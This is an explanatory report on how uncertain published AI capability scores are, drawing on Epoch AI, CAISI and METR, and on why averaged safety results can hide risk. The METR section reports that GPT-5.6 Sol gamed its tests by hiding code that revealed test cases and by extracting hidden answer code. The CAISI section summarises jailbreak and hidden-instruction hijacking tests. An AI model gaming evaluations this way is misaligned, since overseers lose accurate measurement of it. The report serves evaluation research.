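### A perfect score on 30 questions

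CAISI reports 100.0 ± 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME. The uncertainty is zero because the formula depends on p(1 − p), which is zero when the measured score p is 1. It would also be zero if the benchmark had one question and the model got it right. The formula uses the measured score in place of the unknown true score, which works well for mid-range scores but fails at 0% and 100%.

A better approach is to work out which true success rates could plausibly produce a perfect score. Suppose GPT-5.5 can reliably solve a share q of all questions like these. Its chance of getting 30 out of 30 is q multiplied by itself 30 times. If q were 95%, a perfect score would still happen about one time in five. The chance falls to 5% when

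$$q = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$$

A 95% interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from 90.5% to 100%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation. After n successes and no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3/30, or 10%.

If GPT-5.5 also made 210 attempts and all of them counted as independent, the lower limit would be 98.6%. That limit is about right for repeat attempts at the same 30 questions, but it is too high for new questions, which an aggregate is also supposed to cover.

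Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% on this benchmark, which is inside GPT-5.5's interval, but the two models may still differ. Because they answered the same questions, a tester could compare them question by question, which would cancel out much of the luck in which questions were chosen.

Epoch AI changes scores of exactly 100% to 99.9% before fitting the ECI. This keeps the calculation from breaking down, but the adjustment is the same whether the benchmark has 30 questions or 3,000.

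### What the published intervals cover

| Figure | Interval | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general ECI | 90% credible interval | Scatter of scores around the fitted curves, and uncertainty in difficulties and slopes | The choice of benchmarks, the shape of the curve and the one-number assumption |
| Epoch's domain indices | 90% interval from resampling | The same fitted parameters, and which of a model's benchmarks in the domain count | Benchmarks that Epoch doesn't include |
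| CAISI's capability estimates | 95% confidence interval | Uncertainty in the fit to task results (CAISI doesn't describe the calculation) | The choice of benchmarks, the domain weights and the token limits |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | None given with its weights and general testing rules | – | – |

Artificial Analysis does give 95% confidence intervals for its separate rankings of image and video generators, which rely on people's votes.

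A 90% credible interval, unlike a 90% confidence interval, contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model and its priors are right. Intervals reported at different percentages are also harder to compare. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval on the ECI is 6.4 points wide, and a 95% interval would be about 7.7 points wide if the uncertainty is normally distributed.

Intervals can be asymmetrical. In the table behind Epoch AI's chart of the ECI frontier, Qwen3-Max has an estimate of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Reporting the uncertainty as "± 9" would hide that the model is much more likely to be far above that estimate than far below it.

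Epoch's noise term covers every reason a score might miss the curve, including luck, unusual settings and a model's particular strengths. It has one noise level per benchmark, so a score averaged over 16 runs gets the same weight as a score from a single run. It also treats the misses as independent, but a model trained heavily for mathematics will probably beat its predicted score on every mathematics benchmark, and its interval will then be too narrow.

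### Why two models have no interval

Epoch's method produces thousands of plausible solutions, called draws, each with a raw capability for every model. Epoch rescales every draw to fit two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The anchors therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Epoch doesn't know the two anchors' capabilities exactly. The rescaling moves the uncertainty about them into the other models' values, as two invented draws show:

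| | Raw capability, draw 1 | Raw capability, draw 2 | ECI, draw 1 | ECI, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 150 | 150 |
| Model X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 160 | 155 |
| Model Y | 2.4 | 2.4 | 158 | 153 |

Only GPT-5's raw capability changed between the two draws, yet its ECI stayed the same while the ECIs of X and Y changed. X ranges from 155 to 160 and Y from 153 to 158, so their ranges overlap even though X is ahead in both draws. Overlapping ECI intervals therefore don't prove that the order of two models is uncertain. Epoch could make such comparisons much clearer by publishing the share of draws in which one model scores higher than another.

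GPT-5.2's interval, 151.7 to 155.1, lies entirely above GPT-5's score of 150, so GPT-5.2 is very probably better than GPT-5 on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5's interval, 148.0 to 152.7, includes 150, so it could be better or worse than GPT-5.

Models far from the anchors tend to have wider intervals. GPT-5.1's interval is 2.3 points wide, Fable 5's is 6.4, and that of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, is 17.8. Some of the difference is due to the anchors, and some to how many useful scores each model has.

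In an earlier table from Epoch AI, GPT-5 still had an interval, from 147.3 to 156.3. GPT-5.1's interval was nine points wide then, about four times its current width, although the model's estimate has moved by only 0.2 points. The data changed between the two tables, but a drop this large probably comes mostly from how Epoch calculates and anchors the intervals. A reader who saw only GPT-5.1's two intervals could easily think that Epoch had learned much more about the model.

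### The difference between two models

CAISI gives Opus 4.6 a capability of 999 ± 27 and V4 Pro 800 ± 28, both at the 95% level. The difference is 199 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their squares add up:

$$\sqrt{27^2 + 28^2} \approx 39$$

The 95% interval for the difference is therefore 199 ± 39, or 160 to 238. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task are between 2.5 and 3.9 times as high as V4 Pro's.

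The errors probably aren't fully independent, because both estimates rely on the same task difficulties. Even if the errors always went in opposite directions, which would widen the margin from 39 points to 55, the difference would still be far from zero. The kind of uncertainty CAISI measured therefore can't explain Opus 4.6's lead.

V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain. CAISI puts GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, so the difference is 51 ± 54, a range that includes zero.

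The headline figure of eight months has no interval. An interval would have to include the uncertainty in V4 Pro's value and in the trend lines or older models that CAISI used to turn points into months. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI drew a 95% band around each trend line. The band contains the straight lines that fit the leading models' values reasonably well. CAISI assumed that progress follows a straight line, and it didn't convert the band into a range of months.

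Epoch's intervals imply more uncertainty than CAISI's about the gap between the same two models. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.0 and V4 Pro has 149.2, a gap of 5.7 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% margin on that gap is about 3.0 points, or roughly half of it, whereas CAISI's margin is a fifth of its own gap.

One likely reason is that CAISI's model treats every task as separate evidence. If V4 Pro is unusually bad at abstract puzzles, it fails many ARC-AGI-2 tasks for the same reason, but CAISI's model counts these as independent failures. Epoch's model uses a single score per benchmark, so uneven performance across benchmarks widens its intervals.

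### When a scoring decision matters more than chance

More testing can't remove differences in scores that come from how evaluators run a benchmark. Anthropic's score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond is more than three standard errors above Epoch's 55%, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a much more extreme case. METR estimates a model's time horizon from how often it completes software tasks of different lengths. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

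Time-horizon intervals are wide even in ordinary evaluations. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Each limit differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

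| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. Changing the rule from failure to success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Both alternative estimates fall outside the usual rule's interval, so a reader who saw only that interval would not know that a defensible change in scoring could produce an estimate of 71 hours.

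Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The missing results also aren't random, since a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve.

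METR's usual rule seems the most sensible for measuring what a model achieves within the rules, but it is less suitable for judging what the model could do if somebody got it to stop cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

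### Refitting with other benchmarks

An evaluator can measure some of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks by recalculating the aggregate many times with different ones. Ho and colleagues did this for the speed of progress by removing benchmarks at random. Epoch AI does something similar for its domain indices. For each of about 1,000 draws from the general fit, it randomly resamples the model's benchmarks in the domain ten times with replacement, so a benchmark can appear more than once or not at all. It then re-estimates the model's capability from each sample, and the interval is the middle 90% of the roughly 10,000 estimates.

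This technique, called the bootstrap, works poorly with few benchmarks. Epoch publishes a Math-ECI for a model with only two mathematics scores. Half of the new lists for such a model will contain both benchmarks, a quarter will contain the first twice, and a quarter the second twice. If the model does equally well on both, the interval may be narrow even though two tests are very little evidence.

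The same idea gives a rough interval for CAISI's comparison of Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro. On the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, Opus 4.6's score minus V4 Pro's is 14, 5, 16, −2, 1, 17, −5, −1 and −2 points, for an average of 4.8. The standard deviation of these differences is 8.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 8.6 divided by the square root of nine, or 2.9. With so few benchmarks, a 95% interval extends 2.3 standard errors on each side of the average instead of two.

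| What varies (arithmetic on CAISI's figures) | Opus 4.6's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's intervals for the two models, combined | 199 CAISI points | 160 to 238 |
| The nine benchmarks, equally weighted | 4.8 percentage points | −1.9 to 11.4 |
| The five domains, equally weighted | 7.7 percentage points | −3.2 to 18.6 |

Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead on CAISI's suite of nine benchmarks. But if we treat those nine as a random sample of the benchmarks CAISI might have used, the data are compatible with no lead.

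That doesn't mean the models are equally good. CAISI chose its benchmarks to cover particular domains, and a random sample would be unlikely to include three similar mathematics tests. Nine is also a small number for this formula. But the calculation gives a fair idea of how much more uncertain a claim about general capability is than a claim about performance on one suite.

Like the random removals by Ho and colleagues, none of these refits can show the effect of benchmarks that were never in the pool.

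### Ranges of ranks

A leaderboard that lists models from first to last implies more certainty than the data support. A publisher could instead compare the models' score intervals and report the range of ranks each model might plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is its best possible rank plus the number of other models whose intervals overlap its own.

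Epoch's table from early September 2026 makes it possible to report a range of ranks for models on the ECI. Among models released by the end of July, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the four highest values, but each could have ranked anywhere from first to tenth. Kimi K3 was ninth, with a range from first to 27th.

These ranges are probably too wide for comparing most pairs of models, because the anchors create errors that many models share. But a 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten. Epoch publishes values for 264 models, so about 26 of the true values would fall outside their intervals even if every assumption were correct. Ranking all the models within each draw and publishing the middle 90% of each model's ranks would be better, because it would account for the shared errors.

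Ranges of ranks don't show how far apart the models' scores are. Two models could have the same range whether they are half a point or three points apart. The ranges also leave out any uncertainty that the underlying intervals omit, so a different suite of benchmarks could still move a model outside its range.

### Publishing the alternatives

A publisher can also include a sensitivity test, which shows how the result changes under other reasonable decisions. METR did this when it published all three results for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI could do the same for its domain weights. Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro is 7.7 points when the five domains count equally and 4.8 when the nine benchmarks do. Publishing both figures would let readers see that the order of the two models doesn't depend on that weighting choice.

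Sensitivity tests suit decisions about methods and test conditions better than intervals do, because nobody can say how probable each option is. METR's three results aren't equally likely to be right, and averaging them would make little sense. But the lack of probabilities also makes sensitivity tests hard to summarise. Six decisions with three options each give 729 combinations. A publisher will show only a few of these, and may choose ones that leave its headline result unchanged.

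Outsiders can check for this if they have the data. Epoch AI publishes the ECI's code, so anyone can refit the index with different benchmarks or assumptions. Because CAISI's PortBench is private, outsiders can't rerun it with a larger token limit or a different grading method, though they can drop its published scores from a comparison.

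## Reading gaps and trends, and checking them against other evidence

Epoch and CAISI calculate their intervals assuming that their scales are right. This assumption matters little when judging which of two models is better, but much more when subtracting one value from another, drawing a trend line or converting a gap into months.

### Order and equal units

A ranking is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the models but not the distances between them. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal units. The claim that "progress was twice as fast this year" compares two distances, so it requires equal units. The claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which the ECI lacks.

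Three models from a table Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how much the gaps between models depend on the unit. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The other two scales below are simple transformations of the ECI.

| Scale | o1-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gain per year, o1-mini to GPT-5 | Gain per year, GPT-5 to Fable 5 |
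|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 136.6 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| A scale that doubles every 5 ECI points | 1.0 | 6.4 | 35.9 | 6.0 | 35.3 |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 14% | 72% | 97% | 65 | 30 |

The models are in the same order on all three scales. But between the first period and the second, progress is steady on the ECI, becomes nearly six times as fast on the doubling scale, and becomes less than half as fast on the ARC-AGI scale.

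The doubling scale is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that, when the index came out, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the middle row resembles a chart of progress in hours. Epoch regards the ECI itself as linear. It considers a trend's slope meaningless in isolation, but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

Some claims about speed hold even if a scale's units aren't equal. If one company takes a year to get from o1-mini's level to GPT-5's and another takes six months, the second is twice as fast on any of these scales, because both covered the same range.

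### Why the scores hardly determine the unit

The ECI's unit comes from the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores. On that curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark requires twice as large a capability gain as going from 50% to 60%, whereas on a straight line the two gains would be equal.

Ho and colleagues tried both an S-curve and a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%. They compared the two models partly by cross-validation, hiding some scores and predicting them from the rest. The S-curve had an R² of 0.864 and the straight line 0.868, and both had typical errors of about ten percentage points. The S-curve did better on two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one unit over the other.

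Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture. If you replace every ECI value with the model's rank, the ranks still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values. That is less reassuring for a claim of acceleration, which depends on the line bending, not just rising.

Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Researchers face a similar problem when they combine school tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, the differences between pupils can shrink or grow with age, and there is little evidence about which method is right.

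### Whether capability has a natural vertical axis

Even a perfect scale for test performance might not be a scale for capability. Lewis describes two inferences, one from the test score to the skill it measures and another from that skill to what people care about. If both connections are loose, the scores can still rank models correctly, but the gaps between scores won't match the gaps in capability. Sprint times, for example, have equal units, and faster footballers tend to be better, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to running speed.

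The value of a gain can also depend on the task. An autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, so the last fraction of a percentage point matters most. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it usually failed.

People's impressions don't settle the matter either. Many people found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues estimated the first at about 0.6 units and the second at about 1 unit. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later jump less noticeable, or that sparse data may have made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances come mainly from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

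One reply is that some units have a meaning outside the index. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a task, which testers can check by giving both models the same tasks. METR measures time horizons in hours of skilled human work, which has a true zero and a market price. A claim that a model's horizon has doubled is about hours and doesn't depend on a theory of general capability.

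Lewis accepts that these are real units but doubts that they are units of capability. The best chess programs never lose to humans, so on a scale of winning odds they would be infinitely better, although part of their advantage is just that they avoid mistakes. Time horizons give odd results too. At a 50% success rate, METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, this one update would have added more than all previous progress in AI. At an 80% success rate, it would have added only 40% as much as all previous progress.

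The number of hours also depends on who does the work. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks that came up in maintaining METR's code. Slower testers would take longer on every task, which would raise every model's horizon.

The reply is convincing for claims about odds or hours, but it doesn't extend to claims about capability in general. Lewis doesn't conclude that only rankings make sense, because people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without a unit. For example, the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than it is from Iceland. Such comparisons can show that some advances were bigger than others, but not that one was 1.95 times as big.

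### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

Ho and colleagues got the figure of 1.95 by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time and computing where the lines should meet. The lines met in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before that and 0.689 after. The ratio of the slopes was just below the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration. When they included models from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

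Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true rate of progress. When that rate doubled, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when the rate was steady, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. In their shorter summary of the paper, they say the method reliably detects a doubling but leave out the false alarms.

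With a false-positive rate of 38%, most of the method's alarms would be false if real accelerations are rare. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in 10 of 100 periods, and the method catches all of them. It would also flag about 34 of the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI has since repeated the analysis with more data, using models going back to December 2021. It estimated progress at about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, but warned that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dates to October 2024.

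Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. Using data up to a cut-off date, it fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of results, moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. The false-positive rate of the earlier method doesn't apply to this test.

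The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch got the best predictions by fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact form of the acceleration.

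An index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a real change would have been hard to detect.

In the September 2026 update, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already almost five points above the other line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. This may help explain why Ho and colleagues dated the acceleration to April. Their fit used two connected lines, which can't represent a sudden jump, so it may have put the bend too early to compensate.

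Lewis has another explanation for the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The fitted slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the newer tests put more weight on skills that new models are good at, the fit could show a faster rise in "general" capability than occurred.

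METR's measure could have a similar problem. Its suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and progress speeds up around when models have mastered the short tasks. If so, the agreement between METR's measure and the ECI is weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML doesn't combine old and new benchmarks, so its steady trend fits Lewis's explanation as well as Epoch's.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may simply separate models more sharply, which the statistical model is designed to handle. It seems quite likely that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, but less clear that overall progress did. Epoch notes that computers can easily check answers in these two fields, so both fields suit the training methods behind reasoning models.

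Estimates also depend on which models an analyst can access. According to a Globaia web page on AI progress, METR estimated in a November 2026 assessment that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, using the company's own version of the ECI. METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### Turning points into months

There are several ways to convert a gap in points into a gap in months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released on 24 April 2026 and has an ECI of 149.2, Epoch's table and trend line yield three estimates.

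| Method (arithmetic) | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Find the first model that scored at least as high (GPT-5, August 2025) | 8.5 |
| Find when the trend line for the best reasoning models reached 149.2 | 9.3 |
| Divide the gap to the best model at the time (GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7) by 14 points a year | 10.7 |

The first method needs only the order of the models. Any transformation that keeps their ranks would still match V4 Pro with GPT-5, so the objection about units doesn't apply. The result is also close to CAISI's eight months, though the two aggregates share some benchmarks and so aren't independent.

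Estimating a lag by matching scores is also sensitive to small changes in score, because the best score rises in steps. An updated V4 Pro from August 2026 scored 155.18, just above GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07, so the first model to beat it was GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out about six months earlier. If the update had scored 0.2 points lower, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score, the match would have been GPT-5.2 Pro and the lag would have been eight months.

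A trend line smooths out the steps, but the answer then depends on the line's shape. Dividing the gap by the yearly rate requires the scale's units to be equal, and the result is sensitive to recent releases. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro came out one day before V4 Pro. Two days earlier, the best model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6, and the same calculation would have given 8 months instead of 10.7.

Converting a gap in points into months also depends on the assumed speed of progress. A five-point gap is about four months at 14 points a year but ten months at 6. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if it stays the same number of points behind.

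Uncertainty in the scores can produce a wide range of possible lags. V4 Pro's 90% interval on the ECI runs from 147.5 to 151.2. The lower end matches o3-pro, from June 2025, and the upper end matches Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The lag could therefore be about five to ten months, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other models' scores.

All these methods compare public release dates, so they don't cover models that companies have built but not released. They also don't predict when a follower will catch up, because "eight months behind" means that the leaders reached the follower's level eight months earlier. The follower may take longer to make the same progress, or less time if it can copy techniques that the leaders had to invent.

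### Predicting METR's time horizon

The best way to check an aggregate is to see whether it predicts something that its builders didn't use to make it. The capability estimates of Ho and colleagues did this fairly well for the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

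where C is the capability estimate on the paper's original scale.

Some later models allow a rough check of the formula. The predictions below use current ECI values, converted back to the paper's scale using the two models that Epoch fixes at 130 and 150.

| Model | Predicted time horizon (arithmetic) | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
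| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.7 hours | 11.3 hours |

All three predictions are within a factor of two, which is decent for models released after the formula's data ended. But METR's measure is now part of the ECI, so this isn't a fully independent check.

The formula does worse at comparing recent models with each other. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.6's, but METR estimates that Sol's is slightly shorter. METR's figure for Sol is very uncertain and depends on how METR counts cheating, so this mismatch doesn't prove the ECI wrong.

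There are other reasons to treat the R² of 0.85 as only partial support. Both measures come from clearly defined tasks, and software has a large role in both. Both also rise over time, which would produce a fairly good fit even if they depended on different skills. A stricter test would check whether the aggregate predicts time horizons better than release dates do.

The comparison with single benchmarks isn't quite fair either, because the best predictors among them covered at most about half as many models as the aggregate. FrontierMath, for example, had an R² of 0.97 from only about ten models. A benchmark that covers fewer models usually covers a narrower range of capability, which can lower its R² even if it is as accurate. Testing the aggregate and each benchmark on the same models would show whether pooling improves the prediction.

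### Real work and prices

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to find than benchmark results, and it shows smaller gains. According to Lewis, the best time horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026. METR's studies of software developers over this time found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speed-up of about 20%, though the later result has many caveats. Both measures improved, but a fivefold increase in the horizon clearly didn't make developers five times as productive.

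The benchmarks may still be accurate about what the models can do. Developers need time to learn new tools, and a model that can finish a well-specified task may still struggle with a messy project. Lewis adds that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to see. Each of these outcomes depends on much more than capability, so none can simply replace an index, but people care about them directly.

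Another way to check an aggregate is to use it in an economic calculation and see whether the answer is stable, as Zhu did with AI prices. If a new model costs as much as an old one but is more capable, the price of a given level of capability has fallen, even though no posted price has changed. Measuring that fall requires a capability scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful.

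Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose. Zhu estimated that capability-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of this fall came from the models on sale becoming more capable. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data.

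The estimated fall shrank when Zhu removed the six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In two of the three versions of the analysis, the part of the price calculation that depends on capability shrank by about half. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about how large the differences are.

The study tests whether distances on the scale are stable, not whether customers get more useful work from a model with a higher value. The scale contains little direct evidence about paid work. It includes two benchmarks of economically valuable tasks, but only 11 models had scores on GDPval and 12 on the Remote Labor Index. When Zhu looked at the price per completed task instead of the price per token, the data didn't establish any fall in capability-adjusted prices. That result is uncertain because the calculation applies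 token counts from summer 2026 to all earlier months.

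## Pooling results into estimates of risk

An aggregate capability score summarises what an AI model can do. Governments and developers also want to know how much harm a model could cause. That is harder to express in one number, because harm can come from a single dangerous ability in an otherwise ordinary model, and it also depends on the safeguards around the model and on who can use it.

### Why harm doesn't follow the average

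An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for an office assistant that is better at spreadsheets than at letters. But a model's reliable refusal to write insults doesn't make up for helping somebody make a nerve agent.

Averaging scores also ignores how abilities combine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that a cyberattacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Suppose model M succeeds at each step half the time, while model N finds a weakness 90% of the time but writes a working exploit only 10% of the time. Both average 50%, but if the steps are independent, M completes 25% of attacks and N completes 9%. Yet N would be more useful to an expert who can write exploits and only needs help finding weaknesses.

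Giving credit for partial success can also hide a dangerous change. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress towards a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic ran it with prompts to keep trying, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 points and Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.1, less than twice as many. But Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits across all its runs, and Opus 5 produced 99.

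Two products with the same capability can pose different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. A single capability value for the shared weights would not reflect these differences in safeguards and access.

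### Averages, minimums and thresholds

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on ten categories of hazardous request, with 100 requests in each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses in nine categories | 99% | 95% |
| Safe responses in the tenth | 60% | 95% |
| Mean | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Minimum | 60% | 95% |
| Unsafe responses in 1,000 tests | 49 | 50 |

System A is slightly safer on the mean, and system B is much safer on the minimum.

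The mean suits decisions about small, frequent and comparable harms, such as choosing between two versions of a customer-service chatbot. If users send every kind of request equally often and every unsafe response does equal harm, A causes 2% less harm. But suppose an unsafe response in the tenth category does k times as much harm as one in any other. The totals are then

$$\text{A} = 9 + 40k \qquad \text{B} = 45 + 5k$$

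A and B are equally risky when k is 36/35, or about 1.03. If failures in the tenth category are 3% worse than the others, B is safer. An evaluator who uses the mean therefore has to justify the weights.

The minimum is more useful when an attacker can choose what to ask for. A single attempt in the weakest category succeeds 40% of the time against A and 5% of the time against B. The minimum also shows a developer what to fix first. Unlike the mean, it doesn't change if somebody lists a category twice.

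However, a model that responds safely 95% of the time isn't very safe against a persistent attacker. If attempts are independent, B has a 64% chance of giving at least one unsafe response in 20 attempts. The minimum is sensitive to chance. If B's true rate is 95% in all ten categories, its lowest measured score will average about 91%, and adding more categories will lower that average further. The minimum also doesn't reflect how serious each hazard is, although a score of 60% matters much less for rude jokes than for biological weapons.

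An evaluator can instead set a separate threshold for each hazard. If every threshold is 90%, B passes and A fails. But suppose the tenth category is rude jokes, with a threshold of 50%, and one of the other nine is nerve agents, with a threshold of 98%. Then A passes and B fails. Separate thresholds suit decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, because a problem in biology needs a different response from a problem in cybersecurity. However, they don't rank models, and somebody has to justify each threshold, preferably before seeing the results.

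AI developers already make some decisions this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It gives separate findings on cybersecurity, the automation of AI research and the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber. A government that saw only the overall estimate would have overestimated how much time it had to prepare for open-weight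 models with strong hacking skills.

Neither estimate includes the safeguards, which CAISI tested separately. The results were mixed:

- **Openly malicious cyber requests.** CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
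- **Exploit development.** On ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 messages, GLM-5.2 never refused.
- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but more often and in more detail than the American ones.
- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new ones, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models.

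Averaging these results would hide the most useful finding, which is that GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the request sounds malicious. To get the model's help, an attacker may only need to present the same work as a technical exercise.

The two kinds of test also used different versions of the closed models. CAISI tested capability with the developers' filters off and safeguards with the filters on. Both choices make sense, but a single risk score would combine the ability of the unfiltered version with the refusals of the filtered one.

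CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. It therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse GLM-5.2. The cyber estimate matters more than the refusal rate when assessing the risk from a skilled attacker. Refusals matter more for a closed model, because its developer controls the filters and can block an account. CAISI doesn't combine its findings into a risk level, which would require evidence about attackers and their targets.

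### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

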